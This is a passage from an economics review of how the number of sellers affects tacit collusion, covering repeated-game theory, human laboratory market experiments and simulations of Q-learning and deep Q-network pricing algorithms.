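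The cartel shows that thousands of sellers can restrict output when someone keeps individual records and can act on them. It is weaker evidence about tacit collusion, because the federation has legal backing. Independent pricing programs would have to identify and punish an offender without such an organisation.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also predict that targeted punishment has a large advantage even when information is scarce. A group that can check only a few members at a time should do better by punishing the offenders it finds than by threatening to punish everyone. They call for experiments to test this prediction.

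### Communities that meet in pairs

Information can also be plentiful but scattered across players. When the members of a large community meet in random pairs, each player sees what their partner does, so the total amount of information grows with the community. But a player who is cheated is unlikely to meet the cheater again soon, and the cheater's next partner doesn't know what happened.

Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed how players can sustain cooperation even if they cannot recognise one another. Anyone who experiences a defection starts defecting against every later partner. Those partners do the same, and defection spreads through the community until it reaches the original offender. At first the number of defectors roughly doubles each round, so in a community of 1,000, about half are defecting after around ten rounds. The offender is therefore punished much sooner than if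 only the victim retaliated, and a community of patient players can cooperate even though nobody knows who defected first.

However, contagion is another collective punishment, and it is fragile. Ellison pointed out that it would not support cooperation if even one "crazy" player always defected, and he found it rather implausible that everyone in a large population is rational and knows the others' strategies.

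### A few players who always defect

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, show that this problem extends beyond contagion. They assume players are anonymous and each has a small, independent chance of being a "bad apple" who always defects. In a large enough population, almost everyone then defects in every equilibrium. This holds no matter how patient the players are, and even if they can see exactly how many others defected.

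If a rational player imitates a bad apple, the population looks exactly as it would with one more bad apple and no imitator. In a large group, nobody can tell whether there should be 1,000 bad apples or 1,001, so the others cannot respond much to the difference. Bad apples also earn more than cooperators, because they accept their partners' help without giving any. Every rational player therefore does better by imitating them.

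Their theorem gives an upper limit on how much cooperation is possible. Take a dilemma in which each partner gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Suppose each player has a 1 percent chance of being a bad apple. In a population of 1,000, the average player can get at most about half of the gain from full cooperation. In a population of 100,000, the limit is about 5 percent of that gain.

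The same paper considers firms that compete in quantities and observe one another perfectly. Here a bad apple is a firm that always produces the competitive quantity, perhaps because it does not realise the others are trying to collude. If each firm has a small, independent chance of being a bad apple, total industry profits fall towards zero as the number of firms grows, however patient the firms are. Collusion in a crowded market may therefore fail because a few sellers follow a fixed rule whatever the others do. Wang and Wu's more optimistic result about collusion in large markets does not allow for such sellers.

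*Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) drops the strong assumption that players are anonymous. When players can recognise one another, cooperation can survive if the group can give a defector less than the population average. For example, if each player knows who its partner is, rational players can cooperate with one another and defect only against known bad apples. A player who imitates a bad apple then loses every partner's cooperation, so it no longer benefits from doing so.

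Recognising offenders sustains cooperation only if the group can also make them worse off than everyone else. Suppose members of a large group can contribute to a public good and send money to others who contribute. Defectors, who do neither, still enjoy the good and keep their money, so they end up better off than average. Voluntary rewards therefore fail in a large group that includes defectors. Compulsory fines can work because they push a defector's payoff below the average. A wealthy outsider could also sustain cooperation by paying each contributor, since members would not have to fund one another.

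Many situations combine private and public benefits. Suppose that when one player helps another, the helper loses 1 point, the partner gains 3, and every other member of the group gains a smaller amount. The group can withhold the 3 points from a defector, but it can't withhold the benefits that reach everybody. In this example, cooperation in a large group can survive if each other member gains less than 1 point from an act of help, but not if each gains more than 1.

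### What software agents can see and punish

In the standard pricing simulations, each seller sees every rival's last price exactly. But a seller can punish a price cut only by lowering its own price, which takes customers from every other seller as well as the offender. This may work well enough in a market of three or four sellers, but in a much larger market, even a small rate of independent mistakes could make it ineffective.

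Q-learning agents make such mistakes when they explore, and each seller explores independently. If each of ten sellers explores in 1 percent of periods, at least one of them does so in about 10 percent of periods. With 100 sellers, the figure is 63 percent. If sellers answered every stray price cut with a price war, they would spend little time colluding. Many simulations reduce exploration almost to zero, so their later results may overstate how well collusion would survive among agents that keep exploring. Language models that pick their words partly at random may keep making errors indefinitely.

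The theory assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true of sellers that run the same language model. If errors can be correlated across the whole group, Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit on cooperation no longer tightens as the group grows. Their paper does not resolve what happens when errors are only partly independent.

Agents that share a fishery and see only how many fish are left are worse off than the pricing agents, because they cannot identify an offender and can respond only by taking more fish themselves. Conditions can be much better on a trading platform. If the platform keeps a separate rating for each agent, as eBay does for its sellers, the amount of information grows with the number of members. If agents can also refuse to deal with a badly rated member, they can punish it without harming the rest. Having many agents then need not prevent cooperation, unless an offender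 can easily return under a new name.

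## How does group size change what people do in experiments?

In a typical market experiment, students each run an imaginary firm. Every round they choose a price or a quantity, see the results and earn real money in proportion to their profits. They usually cannot talk, so any collusion is tacit. Two sellers often keep prices above the competitive level, while four rarely do. The reason is harder to establish, because adding a seller usually changes the incentives as well as the number of people who have to trust one another.

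### Two, three or four sellers

The best-known experiment on the effect of group size appears in "Two Are Few and Four Are Many" (2004), in which the economists Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler studied quantity competition with two to five firms. Output was more collusive with two firms than with four, according to the literature review in Hanaki and Masiliūnas's *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021). Huck and his co-authors also reviewed many earlier experiments and concluded that four firms are usually enough to prevent tacit collusion. Their title has become a common summary of the whole literature.

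The evidence on markets with three firms conflicts. In *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, Horstmann (2016) combined the results of earlier experiments and ran two new ones, one with identical firms and one with unequal firms. Markets with three firms were as competitive as markets with four. In 2018, Horstmann, Jan Krämer and Daniel Schnurr published an article on the same question, with a meta-analysis and two experiments involving 368 participants. Hanaki and Masiliūnas report that these experiments found more collusion with three firms than with four on two measures, while the meta-analysis established only that two firms collude more than three or four. Any difference between three and four is therefore probably small in ordinary experiments. It still matters to competition authorities, which often have to decide whether to allow a merger that would reduce four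 firms to three.

Prices can also depend on the number of sellers for reasons unrelated to collusion. In some models, each seller has some loyal customers, and all sellers compete for bargain hunters who buy from the cheapest. As sellers join, each is less likely to be the cheapest, so charging its loyal customers a high price becomes more attractive. Average prices in these models can therefore rise with the number of sellers.

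Orzen (2007), in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies*, tested a market in which theory predicts that prices rise with the number of sellers. In some sessions, Orzen randomly reassigned participants to new markets, so they had little opportunity to reward or punish one another, and prices followed the prediction. In other sessions, the same people stayed together. Pairs then charged much more than pairs with changing partners did, while groups of four charged about the same in both kinds of session. As a result, groups of four no longer charged more than pairs when the same people stayed together, and towards the end they charged less.

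### Fewer sellers or better incentives?

Four sellers in a standard quantity market have more reason to defect than two. The critical discount factor is 0.61 with four and 0.53 with two, so a number effect could result from incentives alone. Hanaki and Masiliūnas designed a market in which adding sellers leaves the incentives unchanged. Seller i receives the price

$$p_i = 81 - q_i - \theta \sum_{j \neq i} q_j$$

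where q is output and θ measures how strongly rivals' output lowers the seller's own price. Each unit costs 1 to produce. In a standard market θ is 1, so a seller's profit depends on its rivals' total output, which tends to grow as sellers join. The normalised markets use θ = 3/(n − 1), as Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022) state in a revised version of the paper. This makes θ equal to 3 with two sellers, 1.5 with three and 1 with four, and profit then depends only on the rivals' average output.

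In the normalised markets, output per seller is 10 under joint monopoly and 16 in the single-round Nash equilibrium, whatever the number of sellers. Profits at those outputs and the critical discount factor, about 0.61, also stay the same. If smaller groups collude more simply because fewer people have to coordinate, they should still collude more in these markets.

In the experiment, 360 participants at the Université Côte d'Azur in France played 20 rounds against the same rivals. The profits below are in the experiment's currency, scaled so that the Nash equilibrium gives each seller 386 in every market.

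| Type of market | Sellers | Output relative to Nash equilibrium | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1.02 | 340 |
| Standard | 4 | 1.30 | 230 |
| Normalised | 2 | 0.98 | 387 |
| Normalised | 3 | 0.99 | 371 |
| Normalised | 4 | 1.00 | 372 |

The number of sellers had its usual effect in the standard markets, but no significant effect on average output or profit in the normalised markets. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that the usual effect is caused by changes in incentives, or in which choices stand out, rather than by the number of sellers itself.

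Ordinary mistakes could account for much of the difference in the standard markets. Participants there could choose any output from 0 to 50, so someone clicking at random would produce 25 on average. That looks mildly collusive with two sellers, where the Nash output is 26.7, but very competitive with four, where it is 16. In the normalised markets the options ran from 8 to 24, so random clicking would produce 16 on average, exactly the Nash output. Hanaki and Masiliūnas obtain a milder version of this pattern from quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people choose more profitable options more often but not always.

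The labels on the options also affected what people chose. The researchers renumbered the outputs in the normalised markets from 0 to 16 so that the joint-monopoly output would not coincide with a round number, and they reversed the numbering for half of the participants. Many people still chose "10", which meant an output of 18 under one numbering and 14 under the other. On an index where 0 is the Nash output and 1 is the joint-monopoly output, reversing the labels raised measured collusion by 0.24, whereas the largest difference between market sizes was 0.05.

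These results are weaker evidence about the breakdown of collusion, because even the pairs colluded little, producing close to the Nash output or more. The game also had a fixed last round, so collusion was not an equilibrium at any group size. In the standard markets, measuring collusion by profit gain (Δ) can reverse the result. Average profits there correspond to a Δ of about −1.4 with two sellers and −1.1 with four, which would make the pairs less collusive. With two sellers, the joint-monopoly profit is only 32 above the Nash profit, so profits modestly below the Nash level produce a very low Δ.

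Group size did affect individual choices in the normalised markets. Participants in pairs chose an output closer to the joint-monopoly level than to the other benchmarks in 5.8 of the 20 rounds on average, compared with 4.1 in groups of three and 3.0 in groups of four. Pairs made more extreme choices in both directions, which left their average output almost unchanged. One likely reason is that a single rival's output fluctuates more than the average output of three rivals, so a very high or very low output is more often the best response in a pair.

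In public goods experiments, the effect of group size also depends heavily on what stays fixed as the group grows. In the usual version, each person can keep money or put it into a group project that pays every member, say, 30 cents for each dollar contributed. Each person always earns more by keeping the dollar. But a contributed dollar creates $1.20 in total for a group of four and $30 for a group of 100, so the larger group has much more to gain from cooperation. If the project instead pays out a fixed total of $1.20 per dollar, each member of the larger group gets only about a cent.

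In 1988 Mark Isaac and James Walker found that contributions fell when groups grew from four to ten, but not when the return to each member stayed the same. Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe later experiments with mixed results. In one, with 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100, larger groups contributed more. In another, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return per member was low, and less when it was high.

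The public goods experiments with groups of 100 used far larger groups than the market experiments, but their results are weak evidence of whether 100 sellers could keep prices high. This is because one free rider among 100 contributors does little damage, whereas a seller who undercuts 99 others in a market for identical goods takes all their customers.

### Dilemmas with the same incentives at every size

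Martínez-Martínez and Normann also kept incentives constant, but found a strong effect of group size. Their 142 participants each played 21 games of a dilemma in changing groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Payoffs depended on the share of the other players who cooperated. Participants could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. The screen showed what share of the group was cooperating but not who had defected.

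When participants had only those two choices, average cooperation fell from 57 percent in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine. The actual discount factor was well above the critical one, so impatience cannot explain the decline. Everyone cooperated a substantial share of the time in groups of two and three, but rarely in larger groups. As participants gained experience, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven, but it did not rise in larger groups.

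The effect of group size also depended on the payoffs. In a version where a lone defector gained twice as much as in the basic game, cooperation was lower even in pairs, and group size no longer had a significant effect. When temptation already prevents most cooperation, there is less left for additional players to reduce.

In other sessions, participants used a slider to choose any degree of cooperation between zero and full. This greatly reduced cooperation because too few people were willing to increase theirs first, even though a slider should help cautious people, who can cooperate a little at first and do more if others follow. Group size also mattered less, as each additional player lowered cooperation by about one percentage point, compared with nearly five without the slider.

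The slider sessions suggest why this experiment's results differ from Hanaki and Masiliūnas's. Sellers in Hanaki and Masiliūnas's markets also had many options, 17 in the normalised markets, and rarely colluded at any group size. Small groups may need a clear choice between cooperating and defecting in order to cooperate, and if they rarely cooperate, increasing the group size can't reduce cooperation much. This explanation remains untested, because the experiments differ in other ways, including the fixed last round in Hanaki and Masiliūnas's markets.

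Strategic uncertainty correctly predicts the direction of Martínez-Martínez and Normann's result, but it is a poor guide to where cooperation breaks down. In their basic game, a player should cooperate if they think each of the others is at least this likely to do so:

| Group size | Probability needed, instant reactions | Probability needed, one-second reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
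| 3 | 4% | 13% |
| 4 | 12% | 26% |
| 6 | 28% | 44% |
| 9 | 45% | 60% |

The middle column uses the experiment's time steps of a tenth of a second. With steps that short, someone who thought each of the others had an even chance of cooperating should have cooperated even in a group of nine. But people take longer than a tenth of a second to notice and respond to a defection, so the last column repeats the calculation with a delay of one second. The longer delay makes failure in groups of nine less surprising, but it doesn't explain why groups of four rarely achieved full cooperation, unless their members were very pessimistic about one another.

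Boczoń and colleagues tested the theory more directly by varying both group size and the gain from defecting. In their main game, cooperation succeeds only if every member of the group cooperates. The theory predicts how much the gain from defecting must fall to offset a given increase in group size. Ongoing cooperation did not change significantly when the researchers made both changes together, but it moved strongly in the predicted direction when they changed only the number of players.

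The theory was much worse at predicting how people would start a game. Many people may begin with hopes that have little to do with the number of partners, then adjust once they see how often someone defects. An experiment that recorded only opening moves could therefore miss most of the effect of group size.

Another version of the game required only two of the four players to cooperate, rather than all four. People cooperated less in this version than in pairs, even though the requirement was easier to meet because any two players would do. Each could hope that two others would bear the cost, and the group had no obvious way to decide who should.

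### Talking

Communication should help if the main obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what others will do. Boczoń and colleagues let participants exchange free-form messages before a repeated game began. Initial cooperation rose from less than 1 percent without messages to 95 percent with them, and ongoing cooperation rose to 80 percent. The effect disappeared when the researchers lowered the discount factor until cooperation was only just an equilibrium, so messages could not make up for weak incentives.

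In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) studied communication in a market for identical goods. Students in groups of two, four, six or eight each chose a price from 0 to 100, and the one with the lowest price served all 300 customers. Production cost nothing, so competition should drive the price to almost zero. The groups first played without talking, then with one minute of online chat before each round. There were six groups of each size.

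| Sellers | Average selling price without talk | Average selling price with talk | Average length of agreements at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 10.8 rounds |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 16.0 rounds |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4.3 rounds |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 3.6 rounds |

Talking raised the price in all 24 markets. It did not eliminate the effect of group size, but eight sellers who talked charged slightly more than two who did not. The gain was largest with four sellers, at about 75, compared with 43 for two and 54 for eight. Pairs could already keep prices fairly high without talking, while six or eight sellers had trouble keeping their agreements. The difference in gains between two and four sellers was only borderline significant, so it is uncertain exactly which group size gains the most.

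Even when sellers could not talk to each other, some in the large markets wanted higher prices. Some participants posted high prices as a signal to the rest, but a single low bid was enough to make the signal useless. The average asking price rose from 18 with four sellers to 29 with eight, even though all sales in the eight-seller markets took place at the lowest price, which was about 1. An observer looking only at average asking prices might have concluded that larger markets were more collusive.

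Talking also led to high prices where the theory of repeated games makes them unlikely. After the first 20 rounds, the game continued with probability 5/6 each time, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.83. In theory, eight sellers of identical goods need a discount factor of at least 0.875 to sustain collusion, yet their average price with talk was 55. Prices in these markets declined over time, which suggests that promises only delayed the effect of the incentive to undercut.

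The benefits of talking lasted after the conversation ended. Fonseca and Normann ran another set of four-seller markets in which participants could talk only during the first phase. The average price in the second phase was 67, compared with 6 in markets where participants had never talked. Longer experience alone cannot explain the difference, because four sellers who played both phases without talking still averaged less than 6 in the second. Four people could keep prices high without talking once they had a shared plan and had seen the others follow it.

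The advantage of medium-sized groups depends on the kind of competition. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) compared two, four and six firms in quantity competition. Tacit collusion was again easiest with two firms, but the number of firms made no significant difference when they could talk. The gain from talking therefore kept growing up to six firms, although by less from four to six than from two to four. In quantity competition, a firm that breaks an agreement cannot take every customer at once, which may make agreements among six firms easier to keep.

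### Targeted punishment and long play

Price wars also hurt the sellers who cooperated. In the quantity-setting experiment in *Collusion Among Many Firms* (Roux and Thöni, 2015), participants could punish a particular firm. This option made collusion easier to establish and maintain, especially in markets with more competitors. The result agrees with Sugaya and Wolitzky's argument that targeted punishment becomes more valuable as groups grow.

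Most market experiments last 20 to 50 rounds, which may be too short for people to discover collusion. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015) had participants choose how much to produce in markets of two or three firms for 1,200 rounds. Participants did not know how profits depended on output, but saw every firm's output and profit after each round. The markets became highly competitive within 50 rounds. People often copied the most profitable firm, which is the one producing the most when the market price is above cost, so copying raised output. After about 100 rounds, output began to fall, and it eventually reached clearly collusive levels.

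In *From Imitation to Collusion – A Comment*, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the experiment with six two-firm markets and six four-firm markets, using a more conventional demand curve. Each round lasted four seconds, which allowed 1,200 rounds in a single session. Pairs again became more collusive, and three of the six sustained the joint-monopoly output. Groups of four reduced their output for about 600 rounds, then stopped while it was still above the Nash level. One group of four came close to the joint-monopoly output around round 800 but later returned to the Nash output.

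Over the last 400 rounds, average profits corresponded to a Δ of about 0.34 for pairs and −0.77 for groups of four. Six markets are too few to show that four firms can never learn to collude, but long experience clearly helped pairs more. Together with the collusion among three firms in the original experiment, this suggests that three sellers may behave more like two than like four, given enough time. This fits the dilemmas of Martínez-Martínez and Normann, in which groups of three learned to cooperate and groups of four did not.

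### When nobody gains by defecting

Large groups can also fail where there is no temptation to defect. In a minimum-effort game, everyone chooses an effort level, and each person's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Suppose effort runs from 1 to 7 and a player's payoff is

$$2 \times \text{lowest effort in the group} - \text{own effort}$$

If everyone chooses 7, each player gets 7, and if everyone chooses 1, each gets 1. Every common effort level is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing their effort alone, and all players prefer the one at 7. But a player who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 loses 5.

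If a player is choosing between 1 and 7 and expects the others to do the same, choosing 7 makes sense only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that everyone else will choose it too. As in a social dilemma, this takes more trust in each person as the group grows. In a group of 15, the player needs to think each of the other 14 is 95 percent likely to choose 7.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran such a game in 1990. In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort anyone chose soon fell to the minimum allowed, and most participants lowered theirs too. Pairs who stayed together usually reached the highest effort. The game has the same incentives for a pair as for a large group, so this is strong evidence that group size can change behavior through trust alone.

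Coordination is at risk when the least cooperative person determines everyone's payoff. Someone who drives on the wrong side of the road causes trouble for nearby drivers but does not force the whole country to abandon its convention. Large populations may therefore find it easier to maintain an ordinary convention than a high minimum effort, even though both are equilibria, meaning nobody gains by changing only their own behavior.

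How a group reaches its final size also affects how well it coordinates. In a 2006 experiment, Roberto Weber started minimum-effort games with pairs and gradually added people until there were 12. Groups that grew slowly could maintain higher effort than groups that started with 12, provided the newcomers knew how the existing members had behaved. A newcomer who has seen a record of high effort has good reason to expect it to continue.

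Past success had a less lasting effect in a social dilemma studied by Boczoń and colleagues, who switched some participants from two-player to four-player games halfway through a session and others from four to two. Earlier habits had some influence at first, but cooperation eventually moved towards the usual level for the new group size. The temptation to defect and the sudden doubling of the group may both have made cooperation harder to preserve. Boczoń and colleagues note that behaviour tends to persist more when changes are small or gradual, so cooperation might still survive if a group grew one member at a time.

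## Do reinforcement-learning sellers lose high prices as sellers are added?

In most simulations, high prices disappear as sellers are added. Two algorithms that learn by trial and error can settle close to the joint-monopoly price, while five or more usually end up near the competitive price. The number of sellers at which high prices disappear varies widely between algorithms, partly because each new seller makes the market harder to learn and undercutting more tempting. One early study, in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices, found no steady decline even with six sellers.

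### Q-learning with two, three and four sellers

The best-known figures come from Calvano and colleagues (2020), whose logit market had an average profit gain (Δ) of 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

Prices may have stayed about as far above the competitive level despite this decline. If all sellers in a market charged the same price, these values of Δ would correspond to a price of about 1.77 with two sellers, or about 20 percent above the competitive price of 1.47. With four sellers, the price would be about 1.63, or about 22 percent above the competitive price of 1.33. The sellers' combined gain from collusion would rise from 0.19 to 0.27, but Δ falls because the gain from full collusion would rise faster, from 0.23 to 0.48.

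Calvano and colleagues tested whether punishment supported the high prices by freezing what the algorithms had learned and forcing one of them to cut its price for one period. With two sellers, the rival cut its own price in the next period, and both then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. With three and four sellers, the punishments tended to be longer and harsher, which fits the larger gain from defecting in those markets.

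Part of the decline in Δ occurs because agents have more to learn when sellers are added, but don't explore for longer. An agent's table has 3,375 cells with two sellers, about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four, but Calvano and colleagues let exploration fade at the same speed in every market. By their formula, random choices reach each cell about 21 times with two sellers, once with three and 0.05 times with four. At their learning rate of 0.15, a cell's starting estimate keeps 3 percent of its weight after 21 visits, but 85 percent after one. Agents also reach cells by charging the prices they currently prefer, but this teaches them little about prices they rarely charge. With four sellers, most of the table therefore still holds its starting estimates, which are calculated as if rivals chose prices at random.

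When Calvano and colleagues partly corrected for this in the three-seller market, by having the sellers explore for longer and learn more slowly, Δ rose to about 0.75. So insufficient learning caused about half of the drop from 0.85 to 0.64, and a full correction might have recovered more. They did not report a corrected figure for four sellers.

A full correction would give each cell as many random visits as in the two-seller market. This would require exploration to fade about 21 times more slowly with three sellers and 430 times more slowly with four. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, took 30 price changes an hour as the fastest rate that Amazon's software interface allowed. At that rate, four sellers would take almost 1,900 years to reduce exploration to 1 percent of periods. Firms could train such an algorithm in a simulation but not in a live market.

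Hettich also ran table-based Q-learners in the same market and found less collusion. Δ was 0.67 with two sellers, 0.30 with three and 0.27 with four. Hettich attributed the lower two-seller figure to starting all estimates at zero. Starting estimates should matter more in larger markets, where agents replace fewer of them. The same basic method has produced values of Δ from 0.30 to 0.75 with three sellers, depending on the setup.

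### Deep learning with up to ten sellers

A deep Q-network (DQN) largely avoids the growing table because each new seller adds only one input. Hettich's network had 1,647 adjustable weights with two sellers and 1,679 with three. A DQN also learns faster than a table-based learner. If collusion among DQNs still declines as sellers are added, the size of the table cannot be the reason.

In *Deep Q-learning of prices in oligopolies*, Dawid, Harting and Neugart (2024) simulated the market of Calvano and colleagues with two to five sellers. They trained the networks for 500,000 periods and repeated each simulation 100 times. Average Δ was 0.96 with two sellers and still close to 1 with three. With four, the results varied widely, and prices ended very close to the competitive level in about 20 percent of runs and close to the joint-monopoly level in about 10 percent. With five sellers, Δ was close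 to zero in most runs and above 0.25 in fewer than 10 percent.

Hettich's earlier simulations covered two to ten sellers, but with only ten runs per market size. Collusion declined sooner and had disappeared by seven sellers.

| Algorithm | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers | 5 sellers | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Calvano and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.64 (0.75 with more exploration) | 0.56 | – | – |
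| Q-learning, Hettich | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.27 | – | – |
| DQN, Dawid and colleagues | 0.96 | close to 1 | widely scattered | near 0 | – |
| DQN, Hettich | 0.63 | 0.30 | below 0.20 | below 0.20 | about 0 |
| DQN with summarised prices, Hettich | above 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.27 | falls towards 0 |

The collapse at five sellers persisted when Dawid and colleagues varied the settings. They combined 20 learning rates with 20 speeds at which exploration fades, and average Δ stayed below 0.2 in all 400 combinations. Collusion broke down with fewer sellers when the networks learned from random samples of past experience instead of only the latest period, with Δ below 0.3 in most four-seller runs. The high values for two and three sellers are less certain because they did not vary the settings as widely in those markets.

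Discounting future profits does not explain the decline either. Hettich had the networks maximise their average profit over time, so they did not discount the future. Collusion among five or ten DQNs would therefore be an equilibrium, but the networks do not learn to collude.

Random price choices may be what keeps prices from climbing in the five-seller market. Dawid and colleagues found that in the two-seller market, each seller learned to follow its rival's price increases after a short delay, so both prices rose towards the joint-monopoly price. Most of the rise took place between periods 40,000 and 80,000. At period 40,000, each seller was still choosing a random price about 9 percent of the time. At that rate, two sellers both avoid a random choice in 83 percent of periods, but five sellers all avoid one in only 62 percent. A seller in the larger market therefore gets a less reliable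 response when it raises its price. Dawid and colleagues did not test whether this is enough to stop prices from climbing.

Hettich's results support the idea that agents in larger markets have trouble interpreting their rivals' behaviour. In one set of simulations, Hettich gave each network only the average, lowest and highest price of the previous period instead of every seller's price. This nearly doubled Δ with three sellers, from 0.30 to 0.57, and raised it in larger markets too. Larger networks and training for up to 500,000 periods made no significant difference. A programmer who knows which information matters can therefore unintentionally make collusion easier, but even with summarised prices, collusion did not persist in the largest markets.

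Hettich also found that an additional seller need not reduce collusion if it does not learn. Two DQNs shared a market with a simple program that always matched the lowest price of the previous period, a common rule on Amazon. The DQNs reached an average Δ of 0.73, about as high as without the program. Hettich concluded that additional learners, rather than additional sellers, make collusion difficult. This is too general, because the program was unusually easy to collude with. It followed the others when they raised their prices and never undercut them first. A program that always charged the competitive price would resemble the "bad apples" that Sugaya and Wolitzky showed can destroy cooperation in a large market.

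### Quantity-setters that kept colluding

The main exception to the decline is one of the oldest simulations, *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008), which studied two to six sellers who chose how much to produce. Each seller could produce any whole number of units from 0 to 40, at a cost of 4 per unit, and the market price was 40 minus total output. Each setting had 100 runs of a million periods.

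Waltman and Kaymak compared three kinds of Q-learner. Some remembered the previous period's output and cared about future profits, with a discount factor of 0.9. Others had the same memory but cared only about the current period. The rest had no memory at all. Converted to Δ, their average profits at a learning rate of 0.5 were as follows:

| Sellers | Memory, cares about the future | Memory, current period only | No memory |
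|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Among the far-sighted sellers, Δ fell as the number of sellers rose to four, but then recovered. It hardly changed among the short-sighted sellers and rose slightly among those without memory. When sellers without memory learned much more slowly, at a rate of 0.05, their Δ was only 0.3 to 0.4, but it still did not decline as sellers were added. Waltman and Kaymak acknowledged that this differs from laboratory experiments with people.

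Dawid and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from what the sellers observed. Waltman and Kaymak's sellers remembered only their own output and their rivals' combined output, so they tracked two numbers however many sellers there were. The price-setting DQNs had to track every rival's price separately.

Remembering the rivals' combined output, rather than each rival's output, kept the table much smaller as sellers were added. With two sellers, each table had 41 × 41 × 41 cells, or about 69,000. With six, the combined output could take 201 values instead of 41, which increased the table to about 338,000 cells. If each of the six had remembered every rival's output separately, the table would have had about 195 billion cells, and a million periods would have left almost all of them untouched.

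However, a compact memory does not seem to be enough to preserve collusion. Hettich's summary of past prices also had the same length in every market, and Δ still fell towards zero. Dawid and colleagues argue that a total is a reasonable summary in Waltman and Kaymak's market because profit there depends only on rivals' combined output. They argue that price-setters with a more complicated demand curve need to know individual prices. But the logit formula also combines rivals' prices into a single sum, which is all a seller needs to know about them to work out its current profit, although individual prices matter for predicting how each rival will respond.

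The sellers without memory raise a more serious doubt. Each had only 41 estimates to learn, one for every possible output, so adding sellers did not enlarge its learning problem. This fits the explanation of Dawid and colleagues, but sellers without memory cannot punish anyone, so their high profits do not show that reward and punishment survive the addition of sellers. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, found that price-setting Q-learners without memory eventually reach the competitive outcome if they explore enough, although this can take an extremely long time.

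The far-sighted sellers with memory could have punished defectors. But Waltman and Kaymak reported only outputs and profits, not how the sellers responded to a forced deviation, so it is unclear whether six of them were colluding in the strict sense. The study is good evidence that profits can stay high among six learning algorithms, but much weaker evidence that six can sustain tacit collusion.

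### Algorithms and people in the same market

Calvano and colleagues thought that collusion declined more slowly among their algorithms than among people as sellers were added. But the laboratory markets they used for comparison had different products, prices and demand from their simulations, and they noted that in some newer experiments groups of three or four people had colluded about as much as the algorithms.

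*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared people and Q-learning algorithms more directly by putting them in the same market. Two or three sellers offered identical goods to 60 customers, who bought from the cheapest seller and would pay up to 4. Sellers could charge any whole number from 0 to 5, and production cost nothing. The competitive price was 1 and the joint-monopoly price was 4. People played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new rivals in each game.

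| Sellers | Algorithms after training | People, first game | People, third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.97 | 2.14 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 2.26 | 1.57 | 2.40 |

With two sellers, the algorithms charged more than people in every game. With three, they charged more in the first two games but about the same in the third. Adding the third seller lowered the average price by 1.72 among algorithms and by 0.44 among experienced people. Δ fell from about 0.99 to 0.42 for the algorithms and from 0.61 to 0.47 for people. In this market, the third seller reduced collusion more among algorithms than among people, the opposite of what Calvano and colleagues had suggested.

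Too little exploration is unlikely to explain the algorithms' decline. Each algorithm chose from only six prices, so its table had 216 cells with two sellers and 1,296 with three. At the settings Werner used for the comparison, random exploration alone would visit each cell in the three-seller market about 180 times. The algorithms also learned strategies that made undercutting unprofitable less often in the larger market, in 63 percent of runs with three sellers compared with 81 percent with two. When they did punish undercutting, the punishment lasted about 2.3 periods on average with three sellers and 1.2 with two. Calvano and colleagues also found longer punishments with more sellers.

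The smaller decline among people is less certain. The difference between their two-seller and three-seller prices was statistically significant in the first game but not in the third, and the three-seller result comes from only seven independent groups of participants. The competitive benchmark is also ambiguous, because a price of 2 is another equilibrium of a single round with two sellers but not with three. If 2 is the benchmark for pairs, experienced people covered 42 percent of the distance to the joint-monopoly price with two sellers and 47 percent with three, which is no decline. With the same benchmark, the algorithms still fall from 99 percent with two sellers to 42 percent with three.

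The participants also had far less experience than the algorithms. They played 53 rounds in total, while the algorithms in the three-seller simulations needed about 7.5 million periods just to reduce random exploration to 1 percent. Werner also selected learning settings that had produced a profitable, hard-to-exploit algorithm, as a firm might do before using one. Long experiments by Friedman, Huck and colleagues showed that people can take hundreds of rounds to learn to collude, so more practice might have raised the participants' prices further. But an additional experiment with six games instead of three still found no difference between people and algorithms in three-seller markets after the second game.

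Werner's results therefore show that well-trained Q-learners can collude much better than people in two-seller markets but lose that advantage when a third seller joins. They do not show that algorithms are generally more sensitive to the number of sellers, because the algorithms' prices were already close to the highest possible with two sellers and so had further to fall. Werner also did not test larger markets, where human collusion usually disappears.

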